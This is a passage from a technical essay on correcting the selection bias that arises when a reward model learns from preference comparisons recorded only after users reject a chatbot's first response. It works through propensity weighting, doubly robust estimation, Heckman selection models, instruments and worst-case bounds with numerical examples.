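To apply it to the Bradley-Terry loss, take N turns. Write ℓᵢ for −log σ(reward of winner − reward of loser) on turn i, including the turns where nobody made the comparison. Let Sᵢ be 1 if the log holds a comparison and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the propensity. The developer would like to minimize the average of ℓᵢ over all N turns, but ordinary training averages only over those with Sᵢ = 1. The weighted loss is

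(1/N) × Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / pᵢ.

Turns without a comparison contribute zero, so the developer can compute this from the log. If the data are missing at random, Sᵢ and ℓᵢ are independent among turns with the same log record. The average of Sᵢ ℓᵢ / pᵢ among those turns is then pᵢ × (average ℓᵢ) / pᵢ, the average the developer wanted. The cancellation requires a second condition, called positivity, which is that pᵢ is above zero for every kind of turn.

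Suppose 1,000 users get a bulleted list, and pressing "regenerate" would give them paragraphs. According to the log, 200 of them have asked for paragraphs before. Among those 200, and among the other 800, whether a user rejects the list is unrelated to which format they prefer.

| Users | Turns | Rejection rate | Comparisons | Wins for paragraphs | Weight | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
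| Asked for paragraphs before | 200 | 50% | 100 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 5% | 40 | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14% | 140 | 102 | | 420 |

Paragraphs win 73% of the recorded comparisons, but after weighting they win 420 out of 1,000, or 42%, which is the target preference rate. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the raw data gives paragraphs a reward lead of 0.99, while fitting it with the weights gives the list a lead of 0.32.

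The weights matter here because rejection depends on the user's history as well as on the prompt and the response, and a reward model normally doesn't receive that history.

A developer can estimate the propensities by training a classifier on all turns to predict which ones yield a comparison. This requires a log of the accepted turns, which published preference data sets often omit. Users reject the first response before they see the second, so the chance of rejection can depend only on the prompt, the first response and the user. If some users then ignore the request to compare the responses, the developer multiplies the chance of rejection by the chance of an answer, which may depend on both responses.

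### Large weights and noisy estimates

Weighting removes bias but makes the estimate less precise. Analysts measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each comparison. In the table, the 140 comparisons give only about as much precision as 61 equally weighted ones, because the 40 comparisons with a weight of 20 dominate the result.

The sum of the weights equals N on average but varies by chance. Self-normalized weighting divides by that sum instead of N, which keeps an estimated win rate between 0 and 100%. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) notes that this estimate often varies less but has a small bias. The choice of divisor doesn't affect training, because dividing the whole loss by a constant does not change which reward model minimizes it.

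Clipping, which sets a maximum weight, is a stronger measure. A maximum of 10 raises the effective sample size in the example from 61 to 82, but it also moves the estimated preference for paragraphs from 42% to 50%, part of the way back to the uncorrected 73%. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2020) proposes clipping for recommender systems because the unclipped estimate can vary too much to be useful. The best maximum depends on how much data the developer has, because more data reduces noise but not the bias from clipping.

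### When a few users supply most of the comparisons

Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 prompts. Fifty of them reject 40% of first responses, and the other 950 reject 2%. The fifty supply 2,000 comparisons and the others supply 1,900, so 5% of users account for just over half the data. If 70% of the fifty and 40% of the others prefer shorter answers, and rejection is otherwise unrelated to preference, shorter answers win 55% of the comparisons even though only 41.5% of users prefer them.

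Survey researchers handle this with post-stratification, which sorts people into groups, called strata, and weights each group to match its share of the population. Here, a comparison from a heavy clicker gets a twentieth of the weight of a comparison from anyone else, which brings the estimate to 41.5%. This is inverse propensity weighting with a single propensity for each group. The developer must also choose whether to match each group's share of users or its share of turns.

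When the analyst weights on several traits, such as regeneration habit, language and topic, some combinations may have hardly any comparisons. Raking avoids this by matching one trait at a time. The analyst scales the weights until the groups for the first trait have the right totals, then does the same for the second, which slightly changes the totals for the first, and repeats the cycle until all the totals are right. Raking doesn't guarantee the right totals for combinations of traits, so it can miss a preference found only among, say, users who regenerate often and write code.

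The traits used to group users for reweighting should predict both rejection and preference. Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey suggests that an account's history of giving feedback would work better than demographics, and the developer already has that history.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, explain that reweighting a panel of consumers simulated by a language model can correct the wrong mix of people, but not simulated people who answer differently from real customers of the same kind. Post-rejection data can have both problems, because the data come from the wrong mix of users and, within each group, only from those who disliked the response they got.

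### Adding a model of the missing preferences

A doubly robust estimate uses two models. One estimates propensities, as before. The other predicts the loss on every turn, including those without a comparison. In the notation that Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, use for recommender systems, adapted to comparisons, the loss is

(1/N) × Σ [ mᵢ + Sᵢ (ℓᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ ],

where mᵢ is the predicted loss. The first term fills every gap with a prediction, and the second uses the recorded comparisons to correct the predictions. An accepted turn has no second response, so the developer would have to generate one before predicting which response the user would prefer.

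Suppose the second model predicts that 50% of the 800 users who had never asked for paragraphs prefer them, when the true figure is 30%. Paragraphs win 12 of the 40 recorded comparisons instead of the predicted 20. Each comparison has a weight of 20, so the shortfall of 8 becomes 160 across the 800 users, or 20 percentage points, and subtracting it lowers the estimate to 30%. If the preference model is right but the propensities are wrong, the average shortfall is zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

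When both are wrong, the remaining error for a kind of turn is

(1 − true propensity / estimated propensity) × (predicted preference − true preference).

If the developer also estimates the propensity at 10% instead of 5%, the error is 0.5 × 20, or 10 points. Because the errors of the two models multiply, two fairly good models can give a very good estimate.

Li and colleagues point out that the possible bias and variance of both the weighted and the doubly robust loss grow without limit as estimated propensities approach zero. They also note that the second model has to extrapolate from the recorded cases to the missing ones, which for post-rejection comparisons means from dissatisfied users to satisfied ones. Their method, StableDR, chooses the propensities so that the weighted average of the predicted loss on recorded cases matches its average over all cases. This resembles raking, with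 the predicted loss in place of a trait such as language. StableDR then uses self-normalized weights, which keep the error bounded however small the propensities are.

Tigre and Souto tested a doubly robust estimate in simulated surveys where some people didn't respond. They deliberately made one or both models wrong and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average. The table gives the bias, in the units of the simulated answer, followed by the share of intervals that contained the true average.

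| Simulated data | Both models right | Only propensities right | Only predicted answers right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 0.000; 95.1% | −0.003; 99.9% | 0.000; 92.6% | 0.060; 81.3% |
| Missing at random, skewed mix of people | 0.000; 95.7% | −0.030; 99.5% | 0.000; 94.2% | 0.265; 1.1% |
| Missing because of the answer itself | 0.234; 0.0% | 0.234; 0.0% | 0.234; 0.0% | 0.233; 0.2% |

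In the first two rows, one good model is enough to make the estimate's bias small, as the theory predicts. The intervals are less reliable. In another simulation, only 88% of the intervals contained the true value when the predicted answers were right and the propensities were wrong. A developer who reports a margin of error from a doubly robust estimate therefore needs both models to be good.

If tastes persist, the last row applies. No combination of models helps, because they all assume that people with the same record would answer alike whether or not they responded. Tigre and Souto found the same with real answers from 2,286 Americans who had rated the two main parties on a scale from 0 to 100. They hid some of the ratings and tried to recover the average. When the chance of hiding a rating depended only on recorded traits, the estimates were off by less than 0.03 points on average.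 When it depended on the rating itself, they were off by more than 5 points, and at most 0.4% of the intervals contained the true average.

### What weighting does to a persistent taste

In the business plan example, nine in ten users prefer a frank critique, D, to a noncommittal answer, C, but only the tenth who dislike D ever reject a response. The propensity for turns that begin with D is 10%, so each comparison gets a weight of 10. A thousand such turns yield 100 comparisons, which now count as 1,000, and all of them favor C. Turns that begin with C have a propensity of zero, so there are no comparisons to weight. A developer could notice from the log that users never reject C, but could not tell from it that most users prefer D.

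Accidental rejections partly help. If 1% of satisfied users press "regenerate" by mistake, C wins 85% of the raw comparisons and 51% of the weighted ones, but the true figure is 10%. The accidental presses are a random sample of the turns that begin with C, so weighting recovers those users' preferences exactly, but it cannot correct the turns that begin with D, where 92% of the comparisons still favor C.

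Weighting can also make an estimate worse. In the earlier example with normally distributed tastes, 76% of users prefer A to B, and A wins 79% of the pooled comparisons. Users reject A 16% of the time and B 50% of the time. Weights based on these true rates give both orders equal influence, and A's share falls to 63%. The error grows from 3 percentage points to 13 because the raw data happened to contain the two orders in proportions that cancelled most of the error.

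Reweighting to correct for heavy clickers can also increase the bias. Suppose the first and second responses are equally good and users' tastes persist. Heavy clickers reject 40% of first responses, and the second response wins 80% of their comparisons. Other users reject only 2%, and the second response wins 99% of theirs. The second response wins 89% of the raw comparisons, and post-stratification raises this to 98%, even further from the true 50%. Reweighting gives the largest weights to the comparisons with the lowest propensity, which are also the most distorted if tastes persist.

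Recording users' tastes would not be enough either. In the mortgage example, a record of how much each user likes lists could make the data missing at random. But if everyone who likes lists always accepts them, these users have a propensity of zero and the log contains none of their comparisons. Weighting works only if some users reject a response they like, perhaps because they are in a bad mood or press the wrong button.

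### Tests on ratings and reward models

Recommender system researchers met a similar problem earlier, because people mostly rate the films and songs they like. Schnabel and colleagues constructed a full table of ratings by 944 people for 1,683 films and revealed about 5% of it, strongly favoring high ratings. They used the revealed ratings to estimate the accuracy of several rating predictors. Two predictors had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which ranked them in the wrong order, while the weighted estimates matched the true values.

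In that experiment, the chance of revealing a rating depended on the rating itself, so the data were missing not at random. Weighting still worked because the researchers had set the propensity for each rating value. Someone with only the revealed ratings would not know these propensities.

Schnabel and colleagues also tested weighting on two real data sets in which people had rated some items of their own choice and some chosen at random. The Yahoo data contained over 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 users had picked themselves. To estimate how the propensity depended on the rating, the researchers needed the true distribution of ratings, which they took from 5% of the randomly chosen songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error on the rest from 1.891 to 0.989. In the second data set, 290 paid workers rated coats in a simulated online shop. The researchers estimated these propensities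 only from recorded traits of the workers and coats, and the error fell much less, from 1.202 to 1.093. This comparison is only suggestive because the data sets differ in other ways, but it fits the theory that recorded traits explain only part of why people rate what they do.

Schnabel and colleagues argue that estimated propensities only need to be better than assuming that every rating is equally likely to appear. In their tests, weighting was never worse than no correction, even when the propensities were inaccurate because the random sample used to estimate them was too small. But in the example with A and B, the propensities are inaccurate because they omit the taste that drives rejection, and weighting does worse than no correction. Later research on recommender systems also addressed unrecorded causes. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*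 (2023) describes methods that use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct the propensities learned from a larger biased set.

Reweighting can leave most of the error in place when the analyst records only one cause of selection. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a language model's answer follows from the reasoning it writes, which researchers often run only on problems the model solved. The rate of faithful answers was 50.7% on all problems and about 58% on the solved ones. Weighting each solved problem according to how likely the model was to solve a problem with that number of steps reduced the gap by only 23%. A more flexible estimate of those probabilities reduced it by 34%. No weight exceeded 4 and the effective sample size was 472, so a few extreme weights are unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

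Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test on reward models when they introduced ImplicitRM, a method for learning from signals such as copying an answer. They took three data sets with known ratings, labeled each response as liked or disliked, and simulated users who gave feedback on only some of the liked ones. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

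| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| StableDR | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and hardly better on UltraFeedback, and the doubly robust method did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of confirmed dislikes in the data. The standard methods had to treat every response without feedback as disliked, although users had liked many of them. The results show that a correction can make a reward model worse, but they don't show that weighting would fail in the same way on post-rejection comparisons, which avoid this problem because each has a winner and a loser.

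ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities for each response, that the user likes it and that the user acts on their opinion. Suppose these are 60% and 50%. The user then both likes the response and gives feedback 30% of the time. The other 70% includes 30 points where the user liked the response but did nothing, so ImplicitRM treats a response without feedback as 43% likely to be liked. It then updates both estimates and repeats. This method uses the turns without feedback that training on comparisons leaves out.

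However, the data show only how often users give feedback, which is the product of the two probabilities. A rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users like the response and half of those copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but the feedback alone doesn't guarantee that they are.

The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and response, whether a user acts is independent of whether they like the response. The simulation broke this assumption by making users twice as likely to act on a response they liked. That probably made little difference, because acting on a disliked response left no record. But as described, the simulation also gave all liked responses an equal chance of feedback, so it didn't test the case that motivated the method, in which people readily copy some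 good answers and rarely copy others.

A developer could apply the same approach to rejections by assuming that a user who rejects a response both dislikes it and bothers to press the button. This would help with flaws that people dislike but tolerate. Even perfect estimates would not fix the ranking of C and D, because they would show that nobody dislikes C and a tenth of users dislike D, but not which response most users would choose.

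### Similar methods for other problems

"Doubly robust" has another meaning in research on training language models. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's responses to those of the reference policy. They use two models. One predicts preferences. The other estimates the reference policy, and they use it to weight each existing response by how much more likely the new policy is to write it than the reference policy is. Their estimate approaches the true win rate if either model is correct.

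In a test with synthetic preferences between movie reviews, the true win rate was 68.1%. With enough data, the error in the estimate became small when at least one model was right, but it stayed much larger when both were wrong. Xu and colleagues also trained models to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o picked their method's summaries over those of seven DPO variants in 57.5% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the variant.

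Xu and colleagues assume that a human expert labels every pair of responses. Their weights correct for the difference between the old and new policies' responses, but the estimate doesn't account for users who were never asked. If comparisons were collected only after users rejected a response, the estimate would represent dissatisfied users' preferences as everyone's, even if its preference model predicted those users' preferences perfectly.

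*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses weights to address a related problem. As training changes the policy, its responses differ more and more from those in the reward model's data. The method retrains the reward model on the existing labels, giving more weight to old responses that the current policy would be likely to write. This could reduce the resulting errors, but if those labels came only from users who had rejected a response, the retrained reward model would still reflect only those users' preferences.

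## Can a Heckman selection model recover the true preferences?

Unlike weighting, a Heckman selection model can recover the target preference rate even when persistent tastes drive the rejections. It estimates how strongly users' unrecorded reasons for rejecting a response correlate with their unrecorded reasons for preferring another. The result depends on an assumption about how tastes are distributed. It is also fragile unless the developer has an instrument, a variable that affects whether the log records a comparison but not which response the user prefers. Even with an instrument, the standard version can rank two responses in the wrong order when users disagree sharply about one of them.

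### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman published the method in 1979. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic example, the effect of education on wages, which economists can measure only among people with jobs. If people with poor wage offers tend to stay out of work, the workers with little education are mostly those who got good offers for some other reason. Comparing workers then understates how much education raises wages.

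Heckman's model has one equation for selection and another for the outcome:

S = 1 if a + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

y = m + v, recorded only if S = 1.

Here a and m are the parts that an analyst can predict from recorded features, while u and v are the parts that nobody recorded. The model assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, with standard deviations of 1 and σ and a correlation of ρ. If ρ is zero, the data are missing at random. If it is positive, the people in the sample have unusually high values of v, and their average outcome is

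m + ρσλ(a), where λ(a) = φ(a) / Φ(a).

φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left, so Φ(a) is the probability of selection. λ is the inverse Mills ratio. It is about 0.2 if the sample includes 90% of people, 0.8 at 50%, 1.4 at 20% and 2.4 at 2%.

The two-step estimator follows from this formula. The analyst first fits a probit model to everyone, selected or not, to predict who enters the sample. The analyst uses this model to calculate λ for each person in the sample, then regresses the outcome on the usual features plus λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients describe the whole population.

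The method is weak when the same features determine both a and m. Because λ is almost linear in a over much of its range, the second regression can hardly separate the effect of λ from the effects of those features. An instrument solves this by changing a, and therefore λ, without changing m.

### A version for yes-or-no preferences

Wages are numbers, but a user's preference between two responses is a yes or a no. Van de Ven and van Praag (1981), in *The demand for deductibles in private health insurance*, introduced a selection model for such outcomes, the probit model with sample selection. To apply it to rejections, write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of the first and second responses, and suppose that tastes are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. A user rejects the first response if r₁ + ε₁ < c, and prefers the second if r₂ + ε₂ > r₁ + ε₁. Rearranged into Heckman's form,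 these become

rejects the first if (c − r₁) + u > 0, where u = −ε₁

prefers the second if (r₂ − r₁)/√2 + v > 0, where v = (ε₂ − ε₁)/√2.

Dividing by √2 gives v a standard deviation of 1. Both error terms contain −ε₁, so they are correlated even though the two tastes are independent. The covariance of −ε₁ with ε₂ − ε₁ is 1, and their standard deviations are 1 and √2, so the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

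ρ has that value if tastes persist fully. If only half of the variance in taste lasts until the comparison, ρ falls to 0.35, and if none does, it is zero. Even with full persistence, ρ falls to 0.5 if tastes for the two responses have a correlation of 0.5. A developer could therefore estimate ρ to learn how much of the reason for a rejection carries over into the comparison.

Each turn in the log contributes one of three terms to the log-likelihood:

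- accepted: log(1 − Φ(c − r₁))
- rejected, and the user prefers the second response: log Φ₂(c − r₁, (r₂ − r₁)/√2; ρ)
- rejected, and the user prefers the first: log Φ₂(c − r₁, (r₁ − r₂)/√2; −ρ)

Φ₂(s, t; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below s and t, respectively. Training adjusts the rewards, threshold and correlation to maximize the sum. The term for an accepted turn doesn't contain r₂, so this method, unlike a doubly robust estimate, doesn't require the developer to generate the missing second responses.

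The two-step method is only approximate here. Adding λ to a probit corrects the average of v among users who rejected the first response, but a yes-or-no outcome depends on the whole distribution of v, and selection also makes that distribution narrower and non-normal. In the earlier example, where 76% of users prefer A to B, the second step uses the true rewards and correlation and predicts that B wins 64% of comparisons after users reject A, and that A wins 90% after they reject B. The correct figures are 68% and 94%.

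In *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, Freedman and Sekhon (2010) simulated 500 samples of 1,000 people, with a correlation of 0.6 between the selection and outcome errors. The true effect of a feature on a yes-or-no outcome was 0.75. The average estimate was 0.730 when selection was ignored, 0.816 with the two-step method, and 0.752 with maximum likelihood. The two-step method improved the estimate of the intercept but more than tripled the error in the average estimate of the effect. Freedman and Sekhon advise against using the two-step method for yes-or-no outcomes under ordinary circumstances.

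Freedman and Sekhon found that when the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, standard software can stop in a flat region of the likelihood before it reaches the maximum, particularly when the recorded features have weak effects. The estimates can also be very imprecise. The manual for *heckprobit*, a command in the statistics package Stata, includes an example with 95 households, 59 of which have a recorded outcome. The estimate of ρ is −0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.999 to 0.96. A chat product would have far more data, but that data may still lack the information needed to estimate ρ precisely.

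### What acceptances reveal about reward

In the wage example, the selection and outcome equations have separate coefficients. In the preference model, r₁ appears in both equations, so accepted turns also carry information about reward. As Cattelan notes, comparisons alone can't show whether a response is good or bad in absolute terms, but a rejection shows that the response fell below the user's threshold.

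If every user has the same threshold and tastes for every response are equally spread out, rejection rates alone are enough to recover the true preferences, without any comparisons. Users reject A 16% of the time and B 50% of the time. On a normal curve, the threshold is therefore one standard deviation below A's average utility and exactly at B's, so A's reward is higher by 1. This correctly implies that Φ(1/√2), or 76%, of users prefer A. The comparisons can be used to check whether tastes persist, because B should win 68% of the time after users reject A if they do, but only 24% if they don't.

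This shortcut attributes every difference in rejection rates to a difference in reward. It would therefore give the wrong result in the earlier case, where the same number of users disliked each of two responses but were more likely to press "regenerate" for one of them. A developer could let the threshold vary from response to response, but then a high rejection rate could mean either a poor response or a high threshold, and the acceptances would provide no information about reward.

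The shortcut also fails if one model writes all the first responses and another writes all the regenerations. Users never see the second model's responses first, so we have no rejection rates for them. Suppose users reject 20% of first responses and prefer the second response in 90% of the comparisons. The first three columns of the table show three explanations that fit these figures equally well.

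| Taste that persists | ρ | All users who prefer the second response | Recorded rate if 20% reject | Recorded rate if 10% reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Half of the variance | 0.35 | 76% | 90% | 92% |
| None | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Freedman and Sekhon prove that, in general, the data can't determine ρ if no recorded feature affects either selection or the outcome. The last column shows what an instrument adds. If the developer makes the button harder to reach for a random half of users, and only 10% of them reject the first response, the three explanations predict different results. With 1,000 comparisons in each half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is a little over 1 percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish full persistence from none but too large to distinguish half persistence from none.

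### Howe's test with and without an instrument

The most relevant experiment is in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026), which combined selection models with neural networks. Its regression tasks predicted numerical outcomes, not preferences between a language model's responses. In the main task, the outcome was a wavy function of a single input plus normal noise. Selection removed half of the 2,000 training examples, including most of those with high inputs, and the unrecorded part of the selection rule was correlated with the noise in the outcome.

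Howe then checked how often a 90% prediction interval contained the outcome for inputs with at most a 30% chance of selection. These are the results at an error correlation of 0.9, averaged over eight runs.

| Correction | Instrument | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 64.4% |
| Exact propensity weights | Yes | 43.1% |
| Two-step | Yes | 88.9% |
| Maximum likelihood | Yes | 89.1% |
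| None | No | 28.8% |
| Two-step | No | 40.3% |
| Maximum likelihood | No | 84.7% |

With an instrument, the intervals from both versions of Heckman's method had close to the intended 90% coverage, and the two-step predictions were off by 0.002 on average, against a noise level of 0.5. Although the propensity weights were exactly right, they made the intervals worse than no correction. Howe explains that the weights give the most influence to the examples where selection has distorted the noise most, as in the earlier example with A and B.

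Without an instrument, the maximum likelihood predictions were off by 0.58 on average, and the estimate of ρ was 0.14 instead of 0.9. The intervals in the last row still contained the outcome 84.7% of the time, mainly because they had become so wide. A developer who looked only at coverage could easily miss these errors.

An error correlation of 0.9 is stronger than the 0.71 implied by independent, fully persistent tastes of equal variance. At a correlation of 0.6, the two-step method still raised interval coverage from 77.8% to 88.8% of outcomes. Howe also designed the simulations to satisfy the model's assumptions. In the tests on house prices and wine ratings, Howe imposed the selection but the noise was real. The two-step intervals there were the best calibrated of the practical methods in the underrepresented regions, though clearly worse than those of a model trained on the complete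 data.

Heckman's model did poorly on real data with no instrument. Howe fitted it to tables of published benchmark scores, which have gaps because researchers choose which benchmarks to report. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached 1 or −1, a common sign that the data do not determine it.

Training a reward model this way would probably be harder than training models for Howe's tasks. A flexible network can absorb the correction, which shrinks the estimate of ρ toward zero. Howe prevented this by fixing ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data, and recommends the two-step method as the more stable default. But Freedman and Sekhon advise against the two-step method for yes-or-no outcomes such as preferences, so a developer would have to use the less stable method.

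### Could a chat product supply an instrument?

A valid instrument must change who rejects a response, be unrelated to users' tastes, and not affect how users compare the responses. Random assignment guarantees only that the instrument is unrelated to users' tastes.

Randomizing how visible the "regenerate" button is looks promising because it is inexpensive and the button's size is unlikely to change whether somebody prefers lists to paragraphs, although a very prominent button might suggest that the answer is faulty. But the model's estimate depends on why visibility raises the rejection rate. If a larger button saves effort, mildly dissatisfied users start pressing it too, and the second response's win rate falls as in the table above. If it only helps dissatisfied users notice the option, the added users are just like those who already pressed the small button. The second response might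 then win 90% of comparisons with either button size, even though half of the dissatisfied users never saw the small one. Equal win rates would lead the selection model to imply that tastes don't persist and to estimate the target rate at 90% when it was really 50%.

A larger reject button also adds little data from satisfied users. If it raises the rejection rate from 10% to 20%, the selection model still has to extrapolate from the least satisfied fifth of users to everybody else, and that extrapolation relies on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed.

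The strongest candidate for a variable that affects whether a comparison is recorded, but not which response the user prefers, is a request to compare two responses, sent to randomly chosen users whatever they thought of the first. It might raise the chance of a recorded comparison from 10% to 60%, and it reaches people who would never press "regenerate", so the model needs little extrapolation. The request may still influence the comparison, for example by making a contented user look for faults. Users' reasons for ignoring a request also differ from their reasons for not pressing a button, so a single selection equation should not cover both.

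Latency, the time a response takes, is a poor instrument. Longer answers take longer to write, and busy hours, when the system is slow, may bring different users and requests. A developer could add random delays, but a delay may itself make users less likely to prefer a response when they compare it with another.

Network errors are probably of little use as an instrument, although they are attractive because they seem accidental. If the first attempt produced only an error message, as in the complaints on OpenAI's forum, the user never saw a first response to compare. If the connection failed halfway, the comparison involves a fragment. An error that deletes some comparisons after users have made them is harmless, but it can't serve as an instrument because it doesn't change which users reject a response. To help, a fault would have to force users to regenerate a response they had already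 read in full, and such faults are probably too rare to supply much data.

Another possibility is a user's general habit of regenerating, which every product with accounts already records. In the earlier example of heavy clickers, where reweighting increased the bias, the two groups' win rates match what persistent tastes would produce, so a selection model would estimate the correct 50%. The estimate would be wrong if heavy clickers also had different tastes, which the log can't rule out.

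### Responses that divide users

In one version of the business plan example, nine in ten users prefer the frank critique, D, to the noncommittal answer, C, but users reject D 10% of the time and C 2% of the time. A normal model with equal variances places the threshold 1.28 standard deviations below D's reward and 2.05 below C's. It therefore ranks C above D and estimates that 71% of users prefer C, when only 10% do.

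The developer would see little sign of a problem, because the selection model fits the log closely. Given those rewards and persistent tastes, the model predicts that C wins 99% of comparisons after users reject D, and that D wins 94% after they reject C. Both figures are 100% in the log.

The mistake comes from assuming equal variances. Users' opinions of D have a standard deviation of about 1.2, compared with about 0.2 for C. The correlation between the two error terms is therefore about 0.99 when D comes first and about 0.2 when C comes first, so no single value of ρ is right for both orders.

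Giving each response its own variance doesn't solve the problem by itself. A rejection rate shows only how many standard deviations separate a response's mean reward from the threshold. If tastes persist, a user who rejects one response but would accept the other always prefers the one they would accept, so those comparisons add no information about the variances. Only comparisons by users who would reject both could show which response's reward varies more, and this example has no such users.

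An instrument that moved the threshold far enough would help. If an interface change made users reject anything with a utility below 0.6, the rejection rate for C would jump from 2% to 100%, because hardly anybody likes it much, while the rate for D would stay at 10%. This difference would show that opinions of D are more spread out. But a more visible button would hardly make mildly content users reject everything they don't love.

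Another way out is to assume a different distribution. With independent Gumbel tastes, which lead to the Bradley-Terry model, the likelihood is simpler than the normal one. If q₁ and q₂ are the rejection rates of the two responses and π₁ is the share of all users who prefer the first, the three probabilities are

- accepts the first: 1 − q₁
- rejects the first but still prefers it: π₁q₁q₂
- rejects the first and prefers the second: q₁(1 − π₁q₂)

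where q = exp(−exp(r − c)) for each response. This version estimates from the same rejection rates that 63% of users prefer C, which is still on the wrong side of 50%. For A and B, it gives 73% where the normal model gave the correct 76%. *Heckman Selection Correction Procedure*, an encyclopedia entry, warns that if the errors are not jointly normal, the corrected estimate can be more biased than one that ignores selection.

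Statisticians have developed versions of the model with weaker assumptions. Marra and Radice (2013), in *A penalized likelihood estimation approach to semiparametric sample selection binary response modeling*, allow recorded features to have nonlinear effects. Hasebe's Stata commands use copulas, which join two separately chosen distributions, so the errors don't have to be jointly normal. With either method, a developer still has to assume how the tastes of users who never reject anything are distributed, and can't check that assumption with the log or a weak instrument.

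### Earlier work on comparisons and clicks

Cattelan mentions that Dittrich and colleagues used a form of the Bradley-Terry model to account for missing responses in a 2012 study of the qualities of a good teacher. Gaps in such surveys can be accidental, as in the Vienna survey about semesters abroad, where 91 of the 303 students overlooked the comparison between Paris and Milan. Post-rejection data are harder to handle because the gaps arise from the opinions the developer wants to measure.

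Ovaisi and colleagues applied Heckman's method to search engines. Users can click only on results that the engine shows them, so relevant documents that it ranks too low never get a click. Propensity weighting can't correct for this because those documents have zero chance of being seen. The first step of their method is a probit that predicts which documents the engine shows. The second is a linear regression of clicks on each document's features and the inverse Mills ratio.

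They tested the correction on Yahoo search results rated for relevance by experts, using simulated clicks. It did better than propensity weighting when users read most of what they were shown, but worse when they looked almost only at the top results. The two steps used the same features, so there was no instrument. That may matter less for a search engine, because its decision to show a document depends on features the company has recorded. A user's decision to press "regenerate" depends partly on tastes that no company has recorded, so the results are weak evidence that the correction would work on rejections.

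Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems*, criticize that approach for assuming linear ranking models, which often miss complex relationships between features. Their method first predicts the position that the old system gave each result. It then multiplies the prediction errors by the result's features and adds the products to a model of clicks. It relies on the errors being larger for some results, such as those for rare queries or new items, than for others, instead of relying on an instrument. It did better than existing corrections on benchmark and industrial data. The method would need adapting for post-rejection comparisons, because a rejection is a yes or a no rather than a position in a list.

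No published work seems to have applied a Heckman correction to a reward model, though this is hard to confirm. Doing so would require modest changes to the training code. The reward model would score the first response from each accepted turn and both responses from each rejected turn, and an additional output would estimate the threshold from the prompt, the user's history and any instrument.

With direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer would also have to estimate the constant Z(x) for each prompt, together with the threshold, because the chance of a rejection depends on r₁ alone and Z(x) no longer cancels. As Rawat notes, DPO has no theory of whose preferences count, so it has no built-in way to represent the users who stayed silent.

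## What can be said without knowing why satisfied users stayed silent?

Without assumptions about satisfied users, a developer can say very little about the target preference rate. Suppose users reject 10% of first responses and then prefer the second response in 90% of comparisons. The target rate could still be anything from 9% to 99%. Weak assumptions narrow that range, and a developer can see how much each one narrows it. An AI judge's verdict on the responses could narrow it much further, but only if the verdict is unrelated to rejection among users with the same preference.

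### Worst-case bounds

Write x for the share of accepting users who would prefer the second response. The users who reject contribute 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percentage points, so

target rate = 0.09 + 0.9x.

The log contains no information about x, so x can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives 9%, and setting it to 1 gives 99%. This 90-point gap equals the share of accepted turns, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not narrow it.

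The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) illustrates them with a survey of homeless people, in which researchers want to know how many have a home six months later but can find only some of the people they first interviewed. It also proves that the bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data, so no analysis of the same log could narrow them without a further assumption.

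The second response's reward could be anywhere from 2.3 lower than the first's to 4.6 higher. Worst-case bounds can show which response is better only if more than half of users reject the first. Otherwise, the preferences of users who accept it could always outweigh those of users who reject it.

Election polls have the same problem in a more extreme form. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena poll that reached 1,532 registered voters after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, the result becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

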